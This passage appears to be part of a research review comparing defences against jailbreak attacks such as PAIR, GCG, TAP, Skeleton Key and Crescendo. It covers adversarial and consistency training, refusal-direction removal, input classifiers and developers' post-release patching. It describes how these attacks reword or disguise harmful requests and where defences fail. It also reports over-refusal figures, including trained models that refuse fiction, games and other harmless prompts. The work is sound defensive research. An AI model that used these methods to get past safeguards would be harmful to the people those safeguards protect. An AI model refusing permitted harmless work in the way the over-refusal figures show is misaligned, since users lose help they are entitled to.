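Akhondzadeh and colleagues also examined a Qwen2.5-14B model trained with DAT, an earlier defence that raises the probability of a fixed refusal and lowers that of a harmful reply. The model gave the same refusal in 99.7% of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests. Training had made that refusal more probable and most others far less probable. When the researchers forced the model to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly. It mostly produced broken text and complied in a small share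 of cases.

Their own method is on-policy and uses almost the same loss as Han and colleagues' method. The main difference is that it repeats the attack. In each iteration, they attack the current model with PAIR, GCG and other methods, then train it on the successful prompts. Each iteration therefore uses rewrites that work against the current model, rather than a fixed collection that the model soon learns to refuse.

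They trained on 100 requests and attacked the final models with 100 different ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training | PAIR ASR | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 84 | 79 |
| | DAT | 35 | 50 | 77 |
| | On-policy | 3 | 31 | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 70 | 80 | 64 |
| | DAT | 38 | 42 | 63 |
| | On-policy | 0 | 44 | 63 |

On Llama, the on-policy and DAT models answered about the same share of harmless prompts, but PAIR succeeded on none of the requests against the on-policy model and 38% against the DAT model. This is close to a comparison at equal over-refusal, which is needed to judge sample efficiency. But the on-policy model was trained on PAIR prompts, while DAT built its training attacks differently, so the gap may reflect the training attacks as much as the loss. On Qwen, the lower ASR came with much more over-refusal.

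### The cost in refused harmless prompts

Both on-policy models in that study refused more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts. The trained Qwen model refused 68% of the prompts containing a word with both a harmful and a harmless meaning, up from 8% before training. In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it. MMLU scores fell by less than one point for both models.

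The damage would have been worse without harmless prompts in the training data. In a smaller experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3-8B for one iteration, with and without these prompts.

| Training | XSTest answered, with harmless prompts | XSTest answered, without |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Fixed-target | 40.4% | 1.2% |

The on-policy model answered more prompts but was less robust after one iteration, so the table doesn't show that on-policy training has a better trade-off. After three iterations of fixed-target training, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model still answered only 3.6% of the XSTest prompts.

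Han and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and this experiment makes that a serious gap. Their jailbreak training used only harmful requests. Their on-policy models still answered science and mathematics questions, so they did not learn to refuse everything, but those questions look nothing like harmful requests. The models may have learned to refuse fiction and role-play in general, and the published results don't show whether they did. Without an over-refusal rate, the fall in ASR from 95% to 0% with 100 examples can't yet be treated as a measure of sample efficiency.

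### Training-set size

Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues trained the same model on different numbers of examples, so neither study yields a learning curve. The training sets for Gemini and Gemma varied between 830 and 1,330 pairs only because some models failed more often than others, so a difference in results could come from the number of pairs or from the models themselves.

In contrast, fixed-target consistency training barely changed the average ASR when it was repeated with a smaller training set. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five open models, starting with 400 harmful requests, each in four jailbreak versions that did not come from PAIR. After the same kind of filtering, between 65 and 175 requests remained for each model. The average ASR went from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench,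 and rose from 23% to 25% on held-out requests from the training source.

Han and colleagues needed only 100 rewrites to cut the static ASR from more than 30% to 4% or less, even with fixed-target training, so consistency training does not always need several hundred examples. The two experiments differed in the source and variety of the jailbreaks, the judge and the fine-tuning settings. All the rewrites in the more successful experiment were role-plays and similar scenarios, and a single style may take fewer examples to learn. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

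Both methods use 100 rewrites, but on-policy training takes far more computation. For Qwen3-4B, it made 18 passes through the rewrites and sampled eight replies to each rewrite per pass, or 14,400 replies in total. Fixed-target training made five passes through 100 stored replies. Training all three models took about 16 hours with the on-policy method and about 20 minutes with the fixed-target one. A developer with only 100 observed rewrites could easily run the 16-hour training. The method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues also starts from 100 requests, but it needs about 228,000 attack attempts per iteration, or 1.6 million for the seven iterations on Llama.

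## Whether robustness carries over between attack families

Developers can train only on known attacks, so a small training set is much more useful if it also protects against attacks it doesn't include. Published results for PAIR are mixed. Training against GCG left PAIR mostly effective, and training on PAIR prompts did little against TAP, the attack most similar to PAIR. One of the largest reductions in PAIR's success came from a method that used no jailbreaks in training.

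### Training against GCG

The best-known early test dates from 2024, when Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a defence called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 GCG prompts and updates them as the model changes. At each training step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model to lower the loss

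−log p(refusal | x) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | x)) + L(harmless conversations).

The first term makes a fixed refusal more likely after the GCG prompt x, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, included to keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the prompts in the pool to keep them varied. The full 500 steps took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

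The table compares the R2D2 model with Zephyr, a model built from the same base and trained only to be helpful. The figures are ASRs on HarmBench's self-contained requests.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Human-written templates | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAP | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

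The R2D2 model refused almost every plain request, but PAIR still got harmful replies to more than half of them by rewording them. On the full set of requests, which adds copyright violations and requests with background material, PAIR's success rate fell from 59% on Zephyr, the model R2D2 was trained from, to 48% on R2D2. Zephyr had no safety training, so some of the improvement on plain requests and human-written templates may come from learning to refuse at all rather than from the GCG prompts.

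*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) later reported a similar result from R2D2-style training with a different training attack. The average ASR on three small models fell from 58% to 10%, and the training attack stopped working entirely. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, worked almost as well as before.

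R2D2 also seems to have learned to refuse requests partly because they are phrased as commands. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but agreed when asked politely. Most HarmBench requests are commands, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. Phrasing can't fully explain its refusals, because politely reworded harmful requests succeeded only 12.5% of the time. But a model that relies partly on phrasing is poorly prepared for an attacker that rewrites the whole prompt.

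### Attacks on embeddings and activations

GCG is slow because it searches through combinations of tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced that search with a faster attack on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), makes small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request in ten steps to make a harmful reply more likely. It then trains the model to refuse anyway. The altered embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type, so they are used only for training. CAT mixes in seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

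They calculated that CAT needed about 234,000 passes through the model and R2D2 about 166 million. The R2D2 figure assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 harmful prompts each, taken from the published code. With the 500 steps and eight prompts described in the *HarmBench* paper, it would be about 10 million, still more than 40 times as many as CAT needed.

The table shows ASRs on 40 HarmBench requests before and after CAT.

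| Model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

GCG's success fell sharply on all five models, but PAIR's fell sharply only on Zephyr and didn't fall at all on Phi-3-mini. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that robustness to changed embeddings extends to attacks made of real text, but their results support this much better for GCG than for PAIR.

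The loss function may matter as much as the training attack. A variant called CAPO uses the same kind of embedding attack, but trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply by a set margin, measured relative to the original model. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO cut PAIR's success from 40% to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless commands, compared with 65% after CAT. However, CAPO training used 20 passes through its data and CAT training used five, so longer training could also explain the difference.

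Latent adversarial training changes activations deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted version, in which the changes push the model towards a specific harmful reply. It compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with refusal training under attacks on both embeddings and activations.

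| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With both internal attacks | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 61.3% |

Ordinary refusal training stopped plain requests and most GCG attacks, but PAIR's measured success went up. That rise may not be real, because Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the replies and estimated that, in some cases, most of those the judge had flagged were false positives. The evidence that the internal attacks helped is stronger, since the gap between 14.3% and 3.3% is large compared with the variation across three training runs. Using these attacks took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone.

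### Five defences under the same attacks

Coalson and Hong ran live PAIR and GCG attacks against every defended model, which allows a more direct comparison. They tested CAT, latent adversarial training, and a form of refusal training in which each training reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. This teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to give a harmful answer.

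Their own method, *fail-closed alignment*, builds several separate mechanisms for refusal. Earlier research had found that models represent refusal partly as a direction in their activations, and that removing this direction can stop them from refusing. Fail-closed training repeats three steps, usually ten times:

1. It finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing harmful requests.
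2. It removes this direction and all those found earlier. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, an activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
3. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless prompts it removes nothing, and trains the model to stay close to its original predictions.

The model therefore has to find a new way to refuse in each round. DeepRefusal, an earlier defence, also trains a model to refuse with part of its refusal signal removed, but it removes only one direction, at random places in the network.

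The PAIR columns in the table give the ASR on 200 requests. The last two columns are averages over the five models.

| Training | Llama-2-7B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Gemma-2-2B, PAIR | Gemma-2-9B, PAIR | Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR | GCG | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 18.5% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.0% | 44% | 92% |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 9.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 17% | 59% |
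| CAT | 31.0% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 23.0% | 3.5% | 6% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.0% | 5.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepRefusal | 5.5% | 5.5% | 13.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 6% | 60% |
| Fail-closed | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2% | 80% |

Robustness doesn't seem to carry over between attack families in the results for Llama-2-7B. Training on harmful openings cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 3.5%, but PAIR's only from 11% to 9%, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two PAIR figures overlap heavily (7% to 16% and 6% to 14%). After CAT, PAIR's success rate was 31%, almost three times the original 11%, an increase too large to be due to chance.

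Llama-2-7B is atypical. The same refusal training cut PAIR's success rate by more than half on three of the other four models. On Qwen, it worked much better against PAIR than against GCG, whose success rate fell only from 46% to 43%. On Gemma-2-9B, it did little against most attacks. CAT increased PAIR's success rate only on Llama-2-7B. Even on that model, Xhonneux and colleagues recorded no PAIR successes in 40 requests after CAT, which would be almost impossible if the true rate were 31%. They also recorded none before training, so their version of PAIR was probably weaker.

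Averaged over the five models, CAT reduced GCG's success by 86% and PAIR's by 26%. Latent adversarial training reduced them by 95% and 61%. Both methods gave some protection against PAIR, but much less than against GCG. They also made the models refuse many more of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Fail-closed training reduced PAIR's average success from 24% to 2%, about the same as its result for GCG. Its training data contained 5,000 harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so this robustness had to come from requests that had not been rewritten. Coalson and Hong used jailbreaks, including PAIR, to choose which round's model to keep, but they created those prompts by attacking the undefended model and used different requests from those in the final test.

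The 80% rate for XSTest is less reliable. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest prompts and tested on 50 others, so their models had already seen many examples of the same kinds of harmless request. The 80% is also an average, and the rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 46%.

They also report one of the few results on training-set size. On Gemma-2-2B, they repeated the training with a quarter of the data in each round, or roughly 1,250 harmful requests. The average ASR over all six attacks rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, and the share of harmless prompts answered stayed at about 93%. Most of the 5,000 requests were therefore unnecessary, at least on this model. They don't report PAIR separately for the smaller set. Even 1,250 requests is far more than the few dozen a developer might collect by hand.

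### A trap for suffix attacks

Training aimed at suffix attacks can also help against PAIR. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose 100 rare "trap" tokens and trained models to steer an attacker's suffix search towards them. The search then either stalls or produces a suffix containing trap tokens, which the developer can detect. Part of the loss makes harmful replies less likely when a trap token follows a harmful request.

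PAIR doesn't search for suffixes, yet its average success rate fell from 17% to 6%. It fell from 15% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 21% to 8% on Vicuna-13B. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 14% to 10%, which could easily be chance. PAIR may have succeeded less often because the training also made harmful replies less likely when no trap token was present.

This is weak evidence of general robustness to PAIR, because the training and test requests appear to overlap. The defence remained effective on new and reworded requests, but Du and colleagues tested these only with a suffix attack on Llama-3-8B. They also used an attack other than PAIR to compare Snare with plain refusal training on the same requests. MMLU scores fell by one to four points, and Du and colleagues did not measure how often the models refuse harmless prompts that look harmful.

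### How CHASE trains its defender

The most detailed test of transfer to PAIR comes from CHASE, in which Markasserithodi and colleagues trained an attacker model and then used its prompts to train a defender, Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker started with no examples of jailbreaks. It received a harmful request, wrote eight rewrites, and learned from the score of each one:

score = bypass × intent.

The bypass score rates the target's reply much as StrongREJECT does. Another model gives the intent score, which measures how well the reply fulfils the original request. The formula multiplies the two, so a rewrite with a bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0.1 gets only 0.09. This discourages the drift towards harmless requests that makes PAIR prompts risky to train on.

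Unlike PAIR's attacker, CHASE's attacker produces each rewrite without seeing how the target replied to earlier ones. The defender therefore trained on single rewrites, while PAIR tests it with prompts that an attacker revises after each failure.

In the reinforcement learning stage of defender training, the model sampled six replies to each plain request or rewrite. A compliant reply scored 0. A refusal scored 0.55 + 0.45Q, where Q is a quality rating between 0 and 1, so even the worst refusal scored 0.55. Refusals that gave reasons and pointed to something safe and useful got higher ratings.

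This stage learns from differences in score among the six replies, so it works badly when they are all alike. If the model refuses a rewrite 10% of the time, there is a 53% chance (0.9^6) that all six replies comply and score zero. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none.

Supervised fine-tuning on the best of the model's own refusals then made its behaviour more consistent. If none of its replies to a rewrite was a refusal, another model wrote the refusal.

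### CHASE against PAIR and TAP

To test whether the source of the rewrites mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a control model in the same two stages, but on PAIR prompts instead of the CHASE attacker's rewrites. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores (lower is safer) for 100 requests from each collection.

| Attack and requests | Untrained | Trained on CHASE rewrites | Trained on PAIR prompts |
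|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.080 |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.195 |
| TAP, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.522 |
| TAP, JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.229 | 0.434 |
| AutoDAN, BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.539 |
| AutoDAN, JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.375 |
| PAP, BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.477 |
| PAP, JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.593 |
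| Translation, BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Translation, JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.342 |

Training on CHASE rewrites cut scores under TAP by 46% and 54%, but scores under live PAIR by only 28% and 20%. Most of the decline under PAIR came from weaker answers rather than more refusals. The refusal rate under PAIR stayed at 11% on JailbreakBench. On BeaverTails it rose from 8% to 15%, which accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in the average score. Under TAP, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 51% on BeaverTails and from 41% to 66% on JailbreakBench.

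The weaker answers may partly reflect lost ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem-solving scored out of 10, the defender dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. A less capable model gives less useful answers to harmful requests too. PAIR's attacker may also have had to drift further from the original request to get a reply, which would make the weaker answers a real gain in safety. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

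Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute PAIR's resilience to its use of feedback, since it rewrites its prompts in response to the defender's refusals. But TAP uses feedback too, and its scores fell by about half. The more relevant difference may be that TAP prunes prompts that drift from the original request, which would confine it to requests the defender has learned to refuse, while PAIR can move towards milder ones.

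PAIR's scores fell further when the researchers trained the attacker against the new defender and repeated the process. They dropped to 0.305 and 0.386 after the second cycle and to 0.218 and 0.278 after the third, when the model refused 45% of the time under PAIR on JailbreakBench. PAIR remained the most successful of the five attacks throughout. The researchers report no XSTest or MT-Bench results for the later cycles, so the extra robustness may have come with more over-refusal or further loss of ability.

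### Training on PAIR prompts

The control model shows the opposite pattern. It reduced PAIR's scores by 87% on BeaverTails and 72% on JailbreakBench, but TAP's by only 9% and 13%. PAP scored about the same as before on BeaverTails and 8% lower on JailbreakBench. The small effect on TAP is surprising because TAP and PAIR search in much the same way. Evidently, attacks with similar search procedures can still produce prompts that the defending model handles differently.

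Markasserithodi and colleagues report an average reduction of 43.2% for the CHASE defender and 28.6% for the control. These averages understate the difference in transfer because the control's includes PAIR, the attack it was trained on. Without PAIR, the reductions are 51% for CHASE and 9% for the control.

The control supports the conclusion that CHASE rewrites transferred better than PAIR prompts, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The researchers argue that CHASE's attacker discovered general ways of disguising harmful requests because it had no templates to copy. But CHASE also kept only rewrites that had succeeded against the untrained defender and rewarded its attacker for staying on topic, and either could have produced better training data. The researchers also don't say how many PAIR prompts the control used.

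For a developer who has just seen many PAIR attacks, the control is the better model, as its PAIR scores are much lower than the CHASE defender's. The obvious next experiment is to train on both sources. After seeing R2D2's results on PAIR and TAP, Mazeika and colleagues suggested combining several kinds of attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did so with PAIR, GCG and others and brought PAIR's success rate close to zero, but that is little evidence of robustness to attacks outside the training set.

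### Stored PAIR prompts

Stored PAIR prompts, stored GCG prompts and plain requests all had a 0% attack success rate against the CHASE defender, but stored human-written jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time. Even a fixed prompt could therefore succeed if its style was unfamiliar enough.

The 0% can't be attributed to training, because Markasserithodi and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model. Many of these prompts may have failed against that model too. In the *AttentionSwitch* experiments, 71% of a different set of stored prompts failed against an untrained Llama-3.1-8B.

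The stored and live tests also used different judges, which may explain part of the gap between their results. The difference in judges can't explain all of the gap, since the defender refused only 11% of the time under live PAIR on JailbreakBench.

### The cost of refusing fiction

The CHASE defender answered 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and most of this over-refusal probably came from training. There is no figure for the untrained model here either, but the closely related Llama-3-8B answered 80% and 98% in two other studies. The rate varied greatly with the type of prompt.

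| Type of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Public information about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a harmless second meaning | 44% |
| Harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern as a reasonable trade-off. They cite research in which 98% of jailbreaks collected from the internet used some form of pretending, and note that even GPT-4 refused about half of the prompts about fictional characters' privacy. They also quote XSTest, which suggests that refusing requests for unsafe replies in fictional settings may be worthwhile.

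That suggestion doesn't cover most of what the defender refuses. The XSTest prompts have safe answers, so a model can help with a video game without giving out dangerous information. The defender also refused most of the prompts that used figurative language or an ambiguous word, which need no fictional setting. A company whose users write stories or play games would probably find this defender unusable.

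The balance might be different on another model, since Markasserithodi and colleagues trained only Llama-3.1-8B, with one LoRA configuration. They describe the attacker's training data once as BeaverTails alone and once as BeaverTails and JailbreakBench together. If the second description is right, some of the JailbreakBench test requests may have appeared in training. The BeaverTails results are therefore more reliable evidence of how well the defence handles new requests. On BeaverTails, CHASE reduced PAIR's average score by 28%.

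## Input classifiers trained from one observed jailbreak

A developer can also leave the target model unchanged and add an *input classifier*, a separate model that blocks prompts it classifies as harmful before they reach the target model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained one after observing a single jailbreak from each of six attack strategies, including PAIR. It reduced the average ASR more than 240-fold on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered ones.

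The target model's weights never changed, so these results are not evidence about its own refusals. Without the classifier, every jailbreak would work as before. Training a separate classifier can't damage the target model's abilities, whereas refusal training did in many of the fine-tuning experiments. However, the classifier blocks some harmless prompts, and checking every prompt takes extra computation.

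### The benchmark

Peng and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that discovers a new kind of jailbreak after release and has to update its defences quickly. They ran all six strategies on AdvBench requests, using non-overlapping sets of 100 requests for training, for testing on the same strategies and for testing on altered versions of them.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
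| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request until the target complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides a reworded request in a table or program to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to give a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for a compliant opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
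| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind the open classifier Llama Guard 2. The classifier blocked many-shot jailbreaking every time until the researchers added text to the attack that influenced the classifier's verdict. A classifier built from a language model can therefore itself be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

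The benchmark measures side effects as the share of harmless prompts the system refuses, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It assumes that the company can recognise a harmful reply only after sending it, for example because the check is slow or needs a human reviewer.

### Making variants of a jailbreak

All the defences use *jailbreak proliferation*, in which a language model writes variants of an observed jailbreak. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B one jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then applied it to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests, but do not say whether those requests overlapped with the test requests.

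They then compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and their variants:

- **Fine-tuned classifier.** They trained Llama Guard 2 on the jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Search patterns.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote text patterns that matched the jailbreaks but not a set of harmless prompts. The system blocked any prompt that matched a pattern.
- **Embedding classifier.** A small model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and logistic regression learned to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.
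- **Examples in the classifier's prompt.** Llama Guard 2 received the five most similar known jailbreaks or variants along with each new prompt, without any further training.
- **Protective suffix.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reminders for the target model to consider a request carefully, and the system added a suitable one to each user's prompt.

The fine-tuned classifier worked best. It was trained with LoRA for one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts in batches of 32, or roughly 310 to 375 updates. With one observed jailbreak per strategy, it reduced ASR by 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the altered versions. Search patterns also cut ASR more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they were much less effective on altered prompts, as expected of a method that looks for particular wording.

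Most of the defences improved with more observed jailbreaks, and the tests of the fine-tuned classifier included 1, 5 and 25 per strategy. After training the classifier, Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold so that the system refused harmless training prompts as often as before. Sample efficiency should be compared at a fixed refusal rate, and this adjustment comes close to that.

The harmless prompts are the experiment's weak point because they came from WildChat in both training and testing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate is partly due to the classifier learning what WildChat prompts look like. They also used a version from which automatic tools had removed inappropriate content, so it probably contained few harmless prompts that looked harmful. A classifier trained on 1,000 variants of a fictional jailbreak could learn to block harmless fiction, as the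 CHASE defender learned to refuse it, and the WildChat test might not reveal this.

### How much the variants contribute

The company has to observe only one example of a jailbreak, but the classifier learns from many more prompts. For each observed jailbreak, the training set also contained up to 1,000 variants and about as many harmless prompts.

The fine-tuned classifier's average ASR across the ordinary and altered tests was about 12% without variants and about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreak in the training set without variants until it was just as large, so the ninefold difference came from variety and not from longer training.

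The variants helped the other defences less. ASR roughly halved for search patterns and the embedding classifier, and barely fell for the protective suffix. Peng and colleagues also compared variant-writing models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the fine-tuned classifier, ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall at every step between them.

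A rough calculation shows how much the single example achieves by itself. Let A be the ASR before the update, and assume it was the same on both tests. The reported reductions leave 0.4% of A on the ordinary test and 6.4% of A on the altered one, and the average of the two is 1.3%:

(0.004A + 0.064A)/2 = 1.3%.

This gives A ≈ 38%. The remaining ASR would be about 0.15% on the ordinary test and 2.4% on the altered one. Without variants, training would have cut the average only from 38% to 12%, about threefold.

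The 240-fold figure is uncertain because it is based on few successful attacks. By the same estimate, six strategies, 100 requests and three target models give at most 1,800 attacks, and 0.15% of 1,800 is about three successes. Three more would have halved the reduction. The 15-fold figure for altered attacks is based on more successes and is probably the better guide to what happens when attackers change their methods.

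### PAIR and the other five strategies

Peng and colleagues give the results for each strategy only as graphs, so they don't publish an exact ASR for PAIR, but the averages allow a rough upper limit. If every remaining success had come from PAIR, its ASR across the three target models would be six times the overall average, or about 1% on the ordinary test and 15% on the altered one. The actual rates are probably lower, since some of the successes presumably came from the other strategies.

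One observed example probably reveals less about PAIR than about several of the other strategies. Skeleton Key prompts always make much the same request, while PAIR's attacker can choose a new story or role each time. But most of PAIR's jailbreaks on Vicuna used role-playing, so variants of one typical PAIR prompt may cover a large share of its output.

PAIR prompts are also easy to imitate because they are written in ordinary English. The PAIR variant that Peng and colleagues print keeps both the fictional framing and the harmful purpose, but variants of Cipher and Skeleton Key sometimes failed. In one Skeleton Key variant, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for help building a community warning device. A classifier trained on a prompt like that, labeled as a jailbreak, learns to block a harmless request. Even the printed ReNeLLM variant, which Peng and colleagues present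 as a good one, asks about a different harm from the one assigned.

The altered PAIR prompts are still a static test. The test is also limited because the alterations mostly change spelling and characters, while a live attacker could replace the whole scenario.

Repeated attempts would also matter. If each live attempt had an independent 0.15% chance of success, PAIR would succeed on about 13% of requests with its full allowance of 90 replies. At 2.4% per attempt, it would succeed on about 89%. These figures are only illustrations, since real requests vary in difficulty and a live attacker uses feedback.

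### When patching after the fact can work

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, every developer has to repair some failures after release. Peng and colleagues discuss when repairing failures after release is good enough.

The company first has to notice the jailbreak. It can monitor conversations, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, or both. Reports from well-meaning researchers help most if malicious users rely on similar methods. If one person discovers a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the company may never get the one example it needs to train the classifier.

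The update must then reach users quickly. The delay includes both training the new classifier and checking that it works and doesn't block too many harmless prompts. The variant-making step also needs protection. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that attackers can plant jailbreaks that corrupt the variants, so that the retrained classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses harmful ones.

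Finally, patching is adequate only if the harm done before the patch is tolerable. It suits cases where an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time, because the company can cut off access partway through. It is a poor main defence when one reply can do serious damage.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on this distinction. It covers protections against the use of Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and assumes that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company expected highly effective public jailbreaks that work on most questions in the domain to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each took three days to fix and none overlapped, a new one could appear at most every 15 to 30 days to stay within that limit. If each took ten days to fix, a new one could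 appear at most every 50 to 100 days.

The company also says its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. An attacker who needs only one good answer could get it on the first day.

### What developers report

Anthropic's main filters against jailbreaks check replies as well as prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training them on synthetic examples based on a *constitution*, a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A developer can therefore train them before seeing any jailbreak and change what they block by rewriting the rules. Checking replies should be particularly useful against PAIR, because it is much easier to disguise a request by rewriting it than to disguise detailed harmful instructions in the target's reply.

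*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an early version increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and it presents a system that uses much less compute.

The 2025 safeguards report also tests jailbreak proliferation on attacks written by people. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which outsiders tried to break its classifiers, and split them in half by date. Training on variants of prompts from the first half cut the ASR on the second half about 20-fold, from 11% to 0.53%.

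Splitting the prompts by date makes this a more realistic test than one that mixes old and new attacks. But the test is still static because the people who wrote the later prompts were not attacking the retrained classifier. It also started from roughly 8,000 prompts, so it can't show whether one example would have been enough. The report does not say how many of those prompts were successful jailbreaks or how many variants the company made from them.

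Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that countering attacks that needed a new kind of defence could take weeks or months.

The retrained classifier also wrongly flagged more prompts from a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. But reducing false alarms can take much longer than training. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution, consulting experts and retraining the classifier to allow more harmless uses.

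Anthropic also patched Fable 5 after its release. Researchers at Amazon got around the model's cybersecurity safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier.

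Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It doesn't give a rate for the extra false alarms or explain how much the test cases differed from the original report. The model was unavailable for almost three weeks, but the dates don't show how much of that time the company spent on the classifier.

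The failure was apparently minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging which jailbreaks need the most urgent response. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets the lowest rating, however well it works.

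None of these accounts of repairs to a released model includes the number of observed jailbreaks the company needed. The figure of 16,000 prompts comes from an experiment on old data, not from a patch. There is therefore no published figure from a deployed system to compare with the one-example result.

### Probes inside the model

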